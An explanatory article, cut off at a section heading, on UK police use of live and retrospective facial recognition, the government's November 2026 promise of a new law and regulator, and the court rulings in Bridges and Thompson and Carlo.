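# The UK government's promise of new laws on police facial recognition

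## What is live facial recognition, and how widely do UK police use it?

On 4 November 2026, the UK government promised a specific law on police use of facial recognition in England and Wales, an independent watchdog, and a code of practice that every police force would have to follow (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). None of this is in force yet, and police forces are taking facial recognition cameras to more towns.

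Facial recognition is software that estimates how alike two faces are. Police use it to find and identify people. Most of the public argument is about live facial recognition, in which a camera films people in a street or station and the software immediately compares each face with pictures of people the police are looking for. It appeals to police because a handful of officers can look for thousands of people in a crowd at once. But the system has to measure the face of everyone who passes, so civil liberty groups call it "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", as TechRadar reported in *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

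### One deployment, step by step

A deployment is one operation in which police run live facial recognition at a set place and time. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) described the procedure in November 2026, as the force prepared to use the cameras for the first time.

For each deployment, officers load a set of facial images, called a watchlist, into the system. A senior officer has to authorise the operation. In Avon and Somerset, the watchlist may include people wanted by the courts, people suspected of serious offences, and people who may pose an immediate risk of harm to themselves or others. Watchlists elsewhere have been broad. In *The rise of facial recognition policing*, Wilding (2026) reported finding watchlists with hundreds of children on them, some as young as 12. Watchlists can also include people who are not on the run. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, according to the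 Home Office, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions.

On the day, officers park a marked van with cameras on it, or switch on cameras fixed to lamp posts. They put up signs outside the stretch of pavement that the cameras cover, which police call the zone of recognition, so that people can read them before walking in. Someone who objects can take another street. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which briefs MPs on science, says people can also cover their faces unless police have made a "section 60AA" order. Police use this power when they believe people are wearing something as a disguise.

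The software looks for faces in the video. When it finds one, it converts the facial features into a template, a string of numbers that represents the face. Current systems use a neural network to do this. Developers train the network on large collections of photographs until it produces similar templates for pictures of the same person and less similar ones for pictures of different people. UK forces mostly buy the software from private companies, including NEC, Cognitec and Idemia.

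The system then compares the passer-by's template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. It raises an alert only if the highest score is at least the match threshold.

The police choose the threshold, *t*. POST puts it at 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, in some live systems. This is a score on the software's own scale of likeness, not a 60 per cent chance that the two pictures show the same person. Lowering the threshold means the system misses fewer people on the watchlist but raises more false alerts, in which the person flagged is not the one on the watchlist. Raising it has the opposite effect. The setting matters because the software makes so many comparisons. If 20,000 people walk past during a deployment and the watchlist holds 10,000 images, the software makes 200 million comparisons, so an error that is extremely rare in any one of them may still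 lead officers to the wrong person.

When the system finds a possible match, it alerts officers near the camera. They look at the match, may make further checks, and decide whether to approach the person. If there is no match, the system deletes the passer-by's image immediately. Avon and Somerset Police also delete the watchlist after each deployment.

### Live, retrospective and operator-initiated use

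Police put the same kind of software to two other uses, and both differ from live scanning in where the search begins.

Police use retrospective facial recognition after a crime. An investigator searches a still from CCTV, a phone video or social media against the Police National Database, which holds custody images, the photographs police take of people they have arrested. The system returns the most similar faces, and an operator checks them and passes any match to the investigating officers. POST puts the database at over 16.5 million facial records, and Wilding at more than 19 million custody images. Many of those images show people who have not been convicted. In 2021 the then biometrics commissioner, Fraser Sampson, found that forces were keeping the vast majority of custody images indefinitely, whatever the outcome of the case.

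Retrospective facial recognition is by far the most established use. Alastair MacGregor, the first biometrics commissioner, learned of it at a meeting of police chiefs in spring 2014, five days after the search function launched. Forces had already uploaded 12 million custody images. They ran 3,360 searches that year, according to Wilding, and nearly 20,000 in 2021. The number rose to 85,000 in 2022, after an upgrade to the search algorithm. POST counts 252,798 searches for 2024, and the Home Office (2025), in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, reports over 25,000 a month. The police in Scotland and Northern Ireland use only retrospective facial recognition, so live cameras have spread only in England and Wales.

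In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs a person with a mobile phone app, which checks the picture against custody images on the spot. The technology's main purpose, according to POST, is to identify someone who cannot or will not say who they are. The Home Office sees it as an advantage that officers can do this without taking the person into custody.

In both of these, an officer has already picked out one face and wants a name for it, although the search still runs through stored photographs of many other people. Live facial recognition starts with a list of names and scans whoever comes along. Most of the people it scans are of no interest to the police, which is why the argument about it focuses so heavily on rights.

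### The rights and the institutions

The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty unconnected to European Union membership, binds British police forces through the Human Rights Act 1998. Article 8 protects private life, including information about a person's body such as a measurement of their face. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, and Article 11 protects the freedom to gather peacefully and to associate with others. Cameras affect the rights in Articles 10 and 11 less directly than those in Article 8, mainly because people who expect the police to identify them at a demonstration may stay at home.

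None of the three rights is absolute. The police may interfere with them if the law provides for it and they have a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, but the interference must also be necessary and proportionate. It is necessary if the police have a real need for the measure and nothing less intrusive would do. It is proportionate if what the measure achieves justifies the interference. Scanning a station concourse for an hour to find a man who has just stabbed someone is easier to justify than scanning it daily for people with unpaid fines, even though the camera scans each commuter's face in the same way.

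The Home Office put these two tests at the centre of its consultation, which ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. It accepted that live facial recognition can interfere with the privacy of people who merely walk past the camera. It said that how much justification the police need depends on factors including the seriousness of the harm they want to prevent or detect, whether people give their biometric data voluntarily, and whether the police collect it openly or in secret. The consultation did not cover secret use, which falls under separate, stricter legislation.

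The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, pays for many of the camera vans and is leading the work on the new law, but it does not run the police. England and Wales have 43 territorial forces, and each force's chief constable decides whether to use the cameras. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), which covers London, is the country's largest force and its largest user of facial recognition.

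Oversight is split between the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. The ICO regulates data protection across the economy, and its remit covers facial recognition by both police forces and shops because a facial template is biometric data under the Data Protection Act 2018. The Commissioner, currently Professor William Webster, independently oversees police use of DNA, fingerprints and, more recently, facial recognition. Five people have held the biometrics post permanently since the government created it in 2013, and Wilding found that all five have called for stronger regulation of facial recognition.

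Two campaign groups lead the opposition. Big Brother Watch works on privacy and surveillance, and its director, Silkie Carlo, has taken the Met to court over the cameras. Liberty, a general human rights organisation, says on its *Facial Recognition* page that it wants the government to halt the roll-out and legislate first. It backed the best-known legal challenge to the technology, which the campaigner Ed Bridges brought against South Wales Police. Liberty is also the parent of Liberty Investigates, the newsroom that employs Wilding and has produced many of the national figures on police use. That connection is a reason to read the newsroom's interpretation with some care, although it took its count of faces scanned in 2024 from data the forces publish.

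### From one music festival to a national programme

Leicestershire Police was the first UK force reported to have used facial recognition in public, at the Download music festival in 2015. The Met followed at the Notting Hill Carnival fourteen months later and ran ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019. South Wales Police began its trials in 2017. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of Bridges, and forces stopped live deployments for nearly two years.

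Use has grown steeply since the pause. Liberty Investigates counted 63 deployments of camera vans in 2023 and at least 256 in 2024 (*Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars*). The consultancy Leapwise Advisory analysed deployment data from all forces in England and Wales up to 26 September 2025. It found that ten forces had made 613 deployments since 2015 and scanned 13.3 million faces, as Jacques (2025) reported in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*. Of those deployments, 463 took place in 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, compared with 150 in the previous nine years.

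The number of faces scanned each year has also risen. Forces scanned about 4.7 million in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, and Wilding gives 8.6 million for 2025, the latest full year. That is roughly one scan for every seven residents of England and Wales, though some people were presumably counted more than once, because the system deletes unmatched faces and so cannot identify repeat scans of the same person.

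Government money has driven much of the recent spread. According to the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a "wider deployment" of the technology after the riots of summer 2024, and a year later the home secretary promised ten vans for seven forces. Some of the new vans began operating in Surrey and West Yorkshire in November 2025, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. In January 2026 the Home Office announced that it would buy 40 more, so that every regional force in England and Wales could use them. On 4 November 2026 it described an £11 million investment to triple the number of vans available, but did not give a total. If the tripling refers to those 40 vans, forces had about 20 before and would have about 60 afterwards.

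Counts of forces have climbed too, though they come from different bodies that may not count in quite the same way. The Home Office put the number that had used live facial recognition at ten in December 2025, and POST put it at 13 of the 43 in March 2026. By June 2026 Statewatch's list ran to 14, if one counts separately the forces that it lists in pairs:

- Bedfordshire, Cambridgeshire, Essex, Norfolk and Suffolk in the east of England
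- the Met, Surrey, Sussex, Hampshire and Thames Valley in London and the south
- Greater Manchester and West Yorkshire in the north
- North Wales and South Wales

A force can join the list without owning any equipment. Cambridgeshire used vans from Bedfordshire in Peterborough town centre, for example.

In November 2026, Kent Police, which is not among the 14, ran camera vans in Chatham town centre, according to a local newspaper report listed by the surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest in *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026). Avon and Somerset Police planned a first deployment in Bath for 25 November, with equipment and experienced staff from South Wales Police. Those two would bring the count to 16, more than a third of all territorial forces. Deployments in Norwich or Southampton would not change the count, because the forces that police those cities, Norfolk and Hampshire,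 were already on Statewatch's list in June.

The British Transport Police, which covers the railways and is not one of the 43 forces, has been trialling the cameras at London stations. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that the force had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The force set out its plan to extend the trial to London Underground stations in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*. Outside policing, the Home Office's Immigration Enforcement command is due to expand its use of live facial recognition at ports.

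From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met tested static cameras fixed to lamp posts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London. Until then, it had needed a van for every deployment. The cameras stood at either end of North End, a pedestrian shopping street, and officers could monitor the pictures remotely, according to IET, the engineering institution. Officers on the ground responded to the alerts.

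The static cameras run only during police operations. The Metropolitan Police counted 24 operations in the six months, with 173 arrests, or one every 35 minutes. That implies about 100 hours of running time, a little over four hours per operation. SC Media UK reported in *London police to expand live facial recognition use* that more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras in that time, an average of nearly 20,000 per operation. Running the cameras for longer would therefore mostly take more officers' time, since the technology itself doesn't prevent it once the cameras are up.

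The Met plans to install static cameras next in Soho and the West End, the district of shops and theatres around Oxford Street, by the end of 2026. These areas draw far larger crowds than Croydon, so the number of faces scanned each year is likely to rise again even if no more forces adopt the technology.

### Facial recognition on officers' phones

In November 2026 the Met also began a six-month trial of operator-initiated facial recognition. During the trial, 100 officers will carry the app on their phones, according to the force's announcement, cited by the campaign group Privacy International (2026). The app compares the officer's photograph with about one million custody images, according to a report in The Independent summarised by Crow's Nest. That is a much smaller collection than the Police National Database. Officers do not need the person's consent, but CaraComp's *Facial recognition*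 (2026) says they must explain why they are taking the picture. CaraComp sells face-comparison software, and its post relied on press reports for this detail.

Londoners first heard of the Metropolitan Police's plan to trial handheld live facial recognition from the mayor, Sadiq Khan. He confirmed it on 26 February 2026 in reply to persistent questions from Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises him. The Assembly's announcement, *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026), notes that the Met's website still stated then that the force did not use the handheld technology. By October, the Met's *Live Facial Recognition* page listed it among the typical uses.

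Khan argued that the app lets officers who doubt the name someone gives them check it in the street, instead of having to arrest the person and take them to a police station. Computer Weekly reported his figures of around 100 devices and about £763,000 for the programme. South Wales and Gwent police already use such an app, and *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026) found that other forces were quietly adopting one ahead of a possible national roll-out. It also reported that at least one force had discussed running facial recognition on live video from officers' body-worn cameras, and using cameras on drones to identify people at protests. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, told Wilding that it had no current plans to combine the technology with body-worn cameras or drones.

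Big Brother Watch (2026) objects that the app weakens people's freedom not to identify themselves, which differs from its objections to cameras that scan crowds. People who have done nothing wrong generally do not have to tell a police officer who they are. With the app, the officer can find out from their face, so the freedom to decline loses most of its value, at least for anyone whose picture is in the custody database. The group also found that Black and Asian people accounted for almost one in four uses of the app in South Wales while making up 7 per cent of the population. Because the comparison is with the whole population, it shows that these groups are scanned disproportionately, but it cannot separate officers' choices of whom to scan from differences in whom the police stop in the first place or who refuses to give a name.

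Big Brother Watch wants the police to halt all new deployments until Parliament has decided whether and how they may use the technology. The Home Office, however, said in the consultation that the police already have a legal basis for using facial recognition, and that they need a more specific one to use it with confidence at a "significantly greater scale". The London trial is due to end around May 2027, quite possibly before Parliament passes any such law.

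## What did the government promise in November 2026?

The government made the November promise in response to a consultation that the Home Office had opened on 4 December 2025. The Home Office told Parliament that day that it wanted views on which organisations a new law should cover, when they should be able to use facial recognition, and what safeguards people should have. It also asked about two related kinds of software, which would make the law much broader if it covered them: inferential tools, which draw conclusions about what a person is feeling or doing, and object recognition, which picks out things such as bags or weapons.

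The consultation closed on 12 February 2026. The Home Office was due to respond within 12 weeks, by 7 May, but took almost 38.

The government committed itself to a law before it published its own response. On 13 May the King read out the government's programme for the new session of Parliament, which included a Police Reform Bill. According to *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the bill would make clear when the police can justify using facial recognition and similar technologies, and would create a single expert regulator to give independent advice and oversight. The November announcement, six months later, added the tests that the law would contain, a way for the regulator to go to court, and codes of practice for the police and for businesses.

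Ministers revealed few details in between. In May, an MP asked whether every force would have to publish data on live facial recognition, as the Met does. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, replied only that the new framework would give "due consideration to reporting and transparency", according to the Home Office's *Police* (2026). On 1 July, a minister told the House of Lords that the department was still analysing the responses. A peer objected that a police superintendent can authorise the cameras both for a high street and for counter-terrorism. He replied that she could test the government's proposals once the bill arrived, according to Hansard's *Counterterrorism* (2026). By September, Andy Burnham had become prime minister and kept Shabana Mahmood as home secretary.

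### What the ministers said

On 4 November Jones said the law would set "parameters and principles" for live facial recognition. TechRadar, citing the BBC, reported her view that people "by and large" support the technology but want more assurance about safety and privacy. Jones represents a constituency in Croydon, where the Met installed its first static cameras.

As an example of what the law should rule out, Jones said she would not expect the police to use facial recognition to find her over an unpaid parking fine. That is an easy case, because most parking fines are civil debts that the police do not pursue anyway. Her reported remarks do not settle harder cases, such as a person wanted for a minor theft or for missing a court date over a small offence. Rhodes (2026), in *Sarah Jones sets new Uk Government Facial Recognition Safeguards for 2026*, reported that the law would define what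 police may use the technology for, including catching wanted criminals and searching for missing people.

Mahmood put more weight on the benefits. She called facial recognition "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching" and said clear laws would make its use "watertight" and give the public confidence in it.

Both ministers presented the plan as what the public had asked for, but the consultation is weak evidence of that. It drew 1,261 completed online forms and 588 emails, which the Home Office did not treat as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

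### The commitments one by one

The government can keep a promise like this in several ways, some more binding than others. An Act of Parliament can create powers, duties and public bodies, and normally only Parliament can change it afterwards. A code of practice issued under an Act sets out the detailed rules, which ministers can usually revise with much less parliamentary time. Some administrative steps, such as commissioning a software test, need no new law, and a later minister can easily drop them.

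The specific law on facial recognition needs an Act of Parliament. The Home Office said the law would require police use to be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that officers use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be present in an area. It has not yet defined either term, and its short explanation leaves problems for the bill's drafters.

The explanation of "intelligence led" fits only live facial recognition, where police wait for someone to turn up in an area. It does not fit a detective who searches the Police National Database with a CCTV still, or an officer who photographs a man in front of her to find out his name. Police run far more retrospective searches than live deployments, so it matters what "intelligence led" would require for those searches. The explanation also leaves out missing people, who are not wanted for anything, although Jones expects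 the law to allow searches for them. And "could be present" may be an easy test to meet, because someone the police want could be in the middle of a large city on almost any day.

The Act would have a wide scope, but the government has not yet defined it exactly. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the formal response to the consultation, says the government intends to cover "law enforcement and other public bodies" and to give those it authorises "specific powers and obligations". The Act would therefore expressly permit the police to use the technology as well as limit that use. EconoTimes reported that other public bodies would come under the framework when they use biometric systems for law enforcement or for certain safeguarding work (protecting people at risk of harm). The government has not yet listed those bodies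 or the technologies covered, although its proposals would let Parliament add new technologies later.

The government promised that any technology law enforcement uses must undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias or discrimination by age, gender or race. The Home Office said it would make this requirement "clear", but did not say where. It could write a duty to test into the Act, put the details in the code, or refuse to pay for untested software.

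Some testing has gone ahead without any new law. The Home Office said that it had "independently tested" a new algorithm for retrospective searches, which forces can start to adopt in 2027, and that the algorithm in the vans it funds had already been independently tested. The eventual rule will need to define how separate a tester must be from a buyer such as the Home Office, and set a pass mark. Almost any system makes errors at slightly different rates for different groups, so a test for bias is of little use until someone decides how large a difference is acceptable and at which match threshold to measure it. The government also hasn't said whether forces would have to repeat the tests after a software update, or switch off a system that failed.

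The watchdog also needs an Act, because the government wants it to take over and expand the work of existing oversight roles, and Parliament created the present Commissioner's role by statute. The Home Office says the new body would advise on standards, scrutinise police use and make recommendations to ministers about new technologies. It could also "potentially stop" a force from using them, but only through a court. In extreme cases of non-compliance, the watchdog could pursue enforcement action, and a judge would decide whether to issue an injunction forbidding the force to use the technology. The government has not yet said what would count as an extreme case, whether the watchdog could inspect a force without warning, or how much money it would have.

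The police code of practice needs an Act to make it binding and then a separate document to set out the rules. The government said it would write the code "in consultation with this new regulator", so Parliament will probably pass the Act first, and the government will then set up the regulator and work with it on the code. Ministers could shorten the wait by consulting a temporary version of the regulator while the bill is still in Parliament, but they have not said they will. Otherwise, the rules officers would check before a deployment, such as those on who goes on a watchlist, could be the last part to be finished.

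How the government divides its rules between the Act and the code may matter as much as what the code contains. A later home secretary would find a limit on watchlists hard to loosen if it were in the Act, but easier if it were in the code. That flexibility is useful when the technology changes quickly, but worrying to anyone who expects police use to expand. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the first gap William Webster listed was how the government would split its governance and oversight rules between the two. He also asked what the measures of necessity and proportionality would look like, and who would decide whether a particular use of the technology works and is acceptable.

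The second code is for businesses, including shops, that use facial recognition to tackle crime. The Home Office called it a "legal code", so it presumably needs a basis in an Act as well. It is meant to ensure that businesses use the technology responsibly and in a way that complements police work. This is the vaguest commitment. Ministers have published no draft rules, and Webster pointed out that they have not explained how anyone would enforce the code.

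### Why ministers want a law, and what comes with it

The government does not concede that the police are acting without legal authority now. According to Hansard, a government minister told the Lords in July that the current legal framework allows effective use of the technology. In November the Home Office said that the existing requirements lie across "a vast patchwork system" and that the country needs a clear and consistent set of laws. These positions are compatible, because an officer can have a lawful basis for a deployment and still struggle to piece it together from several statutes, court rulings and codes. Members of the public have the same difficulty and less help when they try to find out their rights.

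Ministers expect a single framework to give the public and the police more confidence. They also want that confidence to lead to greater use of the technology, as they said when they opened the consultation. In May, the Prime Minister's Office described the new framework as essential for public and police confidence in technologies that could bring "major efficiencies". In the response to the consultation, the Home Office said the framework would support the adoption of "emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies", alongside safeguards and oversight.

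The £11 million that the Home Office mentioned in November is almost certainly for the 40 vans it had announced in January, not for any further ones. In July the minister in the Lords had already put the cost of 40 new live facial recognition units at over £11 million, as part of £141 million for AI and automation.

Forces can buy vans without an Act, but binding limits on their use require one, so much of the new equipment will arrive before the new rules unless the bill moves unusually fast. This is one reason people who agree that the country needs a law still disagree about the government's plan.

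### First reactions

Big Brother Watch criticized the technology more than the promised law. Jasleen Chaggar, speaking for the group, said that scanning everyone who passes goes against the presumption of innocence. According to Rhodes, she also complained that thousands of people had objected to the technology and that the government had done nothing with their responses for over six months.

The two main campaign groups, Liberty and Big Brother Watch, had both welcomed the prospect of a new law in May, after the King's Speech. Liberty, which had long called for one, said that the framework would need clear, consistent rules and rigorous oversight. Big Brother Watch doubted that this law would protect people, because the government had already committed itself to a record increase in cameras. In June, digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter setting out the minimum human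 rights protections they expected, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026).

The police response was favourable. The Met said that live facial recognition was making London safer. Al Murray, the director of PoliceAI, a new national centre for AI in policing, said that a clearer framework would help forces adopt the technology consistently and responsibly. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, admitted that the technology had had "a difficult start" and thought the consultation necessary. He supported its use provided that a human officer made the final decision and that legal safeguards and independent oversight were in place.

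Sue Daley of the trade association techUK said its members support clear and consistent regulation, which she considers crucial to keeping long-term public support. The Home Office chose the comments from Murray, Basu and Daley for its own announcement, so they are a poor guide to how opinion divides among officers or technology firms.

Webster's response is more informative because, as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, he currently does part of the job that the watchdog would take over. He called the proposals an important step and welcomed the plan to give the new body compliance powers. Practice differed between forces in the deployments he had recently observed, which supports the case for national standards. But he also said that the government's response "lacks detail in a number of key areas", and he asked whether the watchdog would have the resources and specialist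 staff to match its responsibilities.

### The Police Reform Bill

Facial recognition would be one part of a large bill. The Prime Minister's Office said in May that the bill would also abolish the elected police and crime commissioners who oversee most forces, and create a National Police Service that would absorb the National Crime Agency and Counter Terrorism Policing. Local policing areas would become the foundation of "fewer, larger police forces". Most of the measures would apply only to England and Wales.

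The policing commentator Shaw (2026) reports in *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform* that 29 police and crime commissioners and two deputy mayors have asked Burnham to stop the mergers, and that eleven of the 31 represent his party, Labour. Lord Hogan-Howe, a former head of the Met, has reviewed the number of forces for the home secretary and is believed to have recommended cutting it from 43 to fewer than a dozen. Burnham is reportedly lukewarm about the mergers. Shaw saw no prospect yet of legislation for them, and thought a general election in 2028, which most commentators expect, could end them altogether.

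None of this opposition concerns facial recognition. But as long as facial recognition is in the same bill as the mergers, a dispute over whether Swindon and Land's End should have the same police force can delay the rules on watchlists. The government could avoid that by dropping the mergers from the bill or giving facial recognition its own bill, but it has announced neither.

On 15 September Mahmood told MPs that drafting was "well under way", and that she could give a firmer date for the bill to become law only after presenting it to Parliament (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Webster was still waiting for the bill on 17 November. The next day Mahmood announced around 200 Local Police Commands as the base of the new structure, but the Home Office's *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (2026) gives no date for the bill. At the start of December 2026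 the government had still not published the bill's text.

In the meantime, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, which scrutinises the Home Office, opened an inquiry on 25 November into how police forces use new technologies and whether those technologies deliver the intended benefits. The committee's *New inquiry* (2026) lists live facial recognition as one of the technologies and also mentions concerns about bias.

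## What law governs the cameras today, and what have the courts decided?

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with live facial recognition. Until the promised law is in force, the police rely on a general power to fight crime, and several broader statutes limit how they use that power. None of those statutes specifies whose face may go on a watchlist or where a camera van may park. Police forces set those rules in their own policies. The courts have ruled twice on whether such policies are adequate. The Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's policies inadequate in 2020, and the High Court found the Met's policy adequate in April 2026.

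### The power to use the cameras, and its limits

The police's power to use facial recognition comes from the common law, which judges have built up through their decisions. Officers have a duty to the public to prevent and detect crime, which gives them the power to collect, keep and use information for that purpose. The High Court explained the limits of this power in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The police need a statute to use physically intrusive methods, such as entering a home or taking a DNA swab, but not to film a street or make reasonable use of someone's photograph, even if they do not suspect that person of anything. Facial recognition involves no entry or contact, so the courts have held that the common law power is enough. The same power lets the police compile watchlists, alongside their statutory powers over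 pictures of people they have arrested.

The Human Rights Act 1998 sets the most important limit. Under it, the police act unlawfully if they breach a Convention right, and victims can take the force to court.

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 covers personal data that the police use for law enforcement. A template that identifies someone from their face counts as sensitive data. Without the person's consent, a force can process it only if doing so is strictly necessary for law enforcement and meets a condition listed in the Act. The force also needs a written policy on how it will protect and delete the data. If its plans are likely to put people's rights at high risk, it must first write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks and how it will address them.

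The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. It governs how a police force reaches a decision but does not dictate the result. For example, a force that uses face-matching software has to find out whether the software works less well for women or for Black people, and take the answer seriously.

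Under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, ministers issue a Surveillance Camera Code of Practice. Police forces must have regard to the code, and a court can take into account a failure to do so, but breaking it does not by itself make a force liable. The College of Policing, the professional body for the police, has added national guidance on live facial recognition. Forces give this guidance weight, but Parliament has not voted on it.

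Each force then sets the practical rules in its own policy. A chief constable can replace that policy without going to Parliament, as the Met's chief did in September 2024. A central question in both court cases was whether a document so easy to change can count as "law".

### What "in accordance with the law" means

Article 8 of the Convention allows the police to interfere with private life only if the interference is "in accordance with the law". Articles 10 and 11 use the words "prescribed by law", which both sides in the Met case agreed means the same thing. The interference needs some basis in domestic law, and people must be able to find the rules, understand them and foresee, to a reasonable degree, when the authorities may use the power. The arguments over facial recognition have mostly been about foreseeability.

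Its purpose is to prevent arbitrary power. In a 2019 case, the Supreme Court judge Lord Sumption said that a measure must not give officials so much discretion that its scope depends in practice "on the will of those who apply it". Holgate and Farbey compared two rulings on stop and search to show how much discretion is too much. The Terrorism Act 2000 let officers stop people on a hunch, without suspecting them of anything, and in 2010 the European Court of Human Rights held that this power was too unconstrained to qualify as law. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld a power to search for knives and other weapons, which required evidence of a danger, a defined area, a time limit and a written record of the reasons.

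A broad power can therefore pass if published rules govern how officials use it. The rules can be in a policy rather than a statute, even a policy that covers a single force, if it sits within a wider legal framework and can be enforced effectively. How precise the rules must be depends on how intrusive the power is.

Foreseeability and proportionality are separate tests. If the police published a rule that they would scan every patient at every hospital entrance each morning, everyone could foresee the scans. The rule might well pass the foreseeability test, but it would very probably be disproportionate.

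### Bridges and the missing rules

South Wales Police scanned Ed Bridges twice in Cardiff, in December 2017 and March 2018. According to New Law Journal's *Surveillance technology unlawful* (2020), he was shopping on one occasion and at an anti-arms protest on the other. He was not on the watchlist, and no officer stopped him. The system was small by today's standards. It could match 50 faces a second against a list of under 800 people, according to UK Police Law Blog's *Let’s face it*.

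The High Court ruled for the police in 2019. It accepted that the cameras interfere with Article 8 rights even if the software deletes a face almost at once, because, unlike an ordinary photograph, they extract biometric data unique to the person. But it found that the statutes, the camera code and the force's policies together made the rules clear enough.

On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal overturned that decision in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Bridges won on three of his five grounds, as Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) noted.

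His main success was on whether the use of the cameras was in accordance with the law. The judges considered live facial recognition more intrusive than keeping photographs and intelligence notes on a database, but less intrusive than keeping fingerprints and DNA. The technology was new and automated, used sensitive data, and processed the faces of large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police. So the rules had to be fairly precise, and the judges found two gaps in them.

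The Court of Appeal concluded that individual officers had too much discretion over who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. The force's documents named some clear groups for watchlists, such as suspects and people wanted on a warrant, but they also allowed "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. The documents had no criteria for choosing camera locations.

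The force had also failed to carry out a proper data protection impact assessment. It had breached the equality duty because, according to *AI and Policing* on the barristers' blog Panopticon, it had not taken reasonable steps to assess whether the software had unacceptable racial or sexual biases. The court did not find that the software was biased.

Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges considered the effect on him negligible and refused to give it more weight just because the cameras had affected thousands of others in the same way. Campaigners often cite the millions of faces that forces scan each year, but this part of the ruling makes that number much less useful in court.

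The remedy was also modest. Bridges's lawyers had argued that the police should need reason to suspect that the people they sought would be at the location, and that watchlists should contain only serious criminals still at large. Neither court thought the law required those safeguards. The Court of Appeal left the police to write the missing rules, so forces could resume using the cameras once they had better policies, without new legislation.

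### Thompson's stop and the case that followed

On 23 February 2024, the Met's cameras near London Bridge station wrongly matched Shaun Thompson to his brother, who was on the force's watchlist and wanted on a warrant for breaching bail. Officers stopped Thompson, who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that patrols the streets to keep young people out of gangs. His brother was accused of causing grievous bodily harm to Thompson himself.

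According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted that they had the right man but questioned him anyway and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after he showed them a picture of his passport on his phone and they checked police records on his brother. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* adds that they inspected him for scars and tattoos and held him for over 20 minutes. The group's earlier *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition* put the time at almost 30 minutes.

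Thompson and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch sued the Met in May 2024. Carlo said she had stayed away from a protest at the King's coronation, and avoids the Notting Hill Carnival, because of the cameras. In June the Met asked to pause the case while it reviewed its policy, and it published a new one on 11 September. The claimants then challenged the new policy and agreed to drop their case against the old one, which had been in force when officers stopped Thompson. As part of that agreement, the Met paid him an undisclosed sum in December 2024. The High Court therefore never decided whether the stop was lawful.

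Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with the new policy, but the dates only partly support this. The Met decided on a review on 14 March 2024, three weeks after the stop and ten weeks before the claim. But it did not acknowledge that parts of the old policy were unclear, and could look more permissive than it intended, until it responded to the claim.

The group also says the new policy removed broad watchlist categories for people at "risk of harm", "victims" and "associates". But the 2024 policy still lets the Met list vulnerable people and victims of serious crime if it has specific intelligence that they are likely to be in the area.

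### The Met's three permitted uses

Under the 2024 policy, the Met may use the cameras in only three situations, which it calls use cases:

- **Use Case A** covers hotspots. A crime hotspot is a small area with a high or fast-rising crime rate, and a missing person hotspot is one where missing people are likely to be.
- **Use Case B** covers security operations that protect critical national infrastructure, or public events where intelligence points to a likely threat to safety. The Met used it for Heathrow Airport in November 2025 and for the Notting Hill Carnival that August.
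- **Use Case C** covers places where specific intelligence indicates that a particular person who qualifies for a watchlist is likely to be.

Each use case has its own rules on whom police may put on the watchlist and where they may place the cameras. A senior officer may authorise a deployment only if they decide that it is likely to achieve its aim and is necessary and proportionate. Under the policy, police should take particular care near places such as clinics, schools, places of worship and polling stations.

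The court case was about crime hotspots, where the policy has the loosest connection between the place and the people the Met is looking for. Officers identify the main types of crime in each hotspot. The watchlist can then include people the local command suspects of those types of crime, and people under court orders connected with such crimes. Whatever the hotspot's main crimes, the watchlist can also include anyone the Met suspects of a serious crime, anyone wanted by the courts, and offenders under formal public protection arrangements.

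These categories go well beyond dangerous criminals. Eligible crimes include theft, fraud, property damage and immigration offences, and there is no minimum level of seriousness for people wanted by the courts. The policy covers the harder cases that Sarah Jones's example of a parking fine did not address. A watchlist can include a suspected shoplifter, if theft is one of the main crimes in that hotspot, or someone who missed a court date over a minor offence. The officer in charge would still have to judge the whole deployment proportionate.

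### Drawing hotspots on a hexagonal grid

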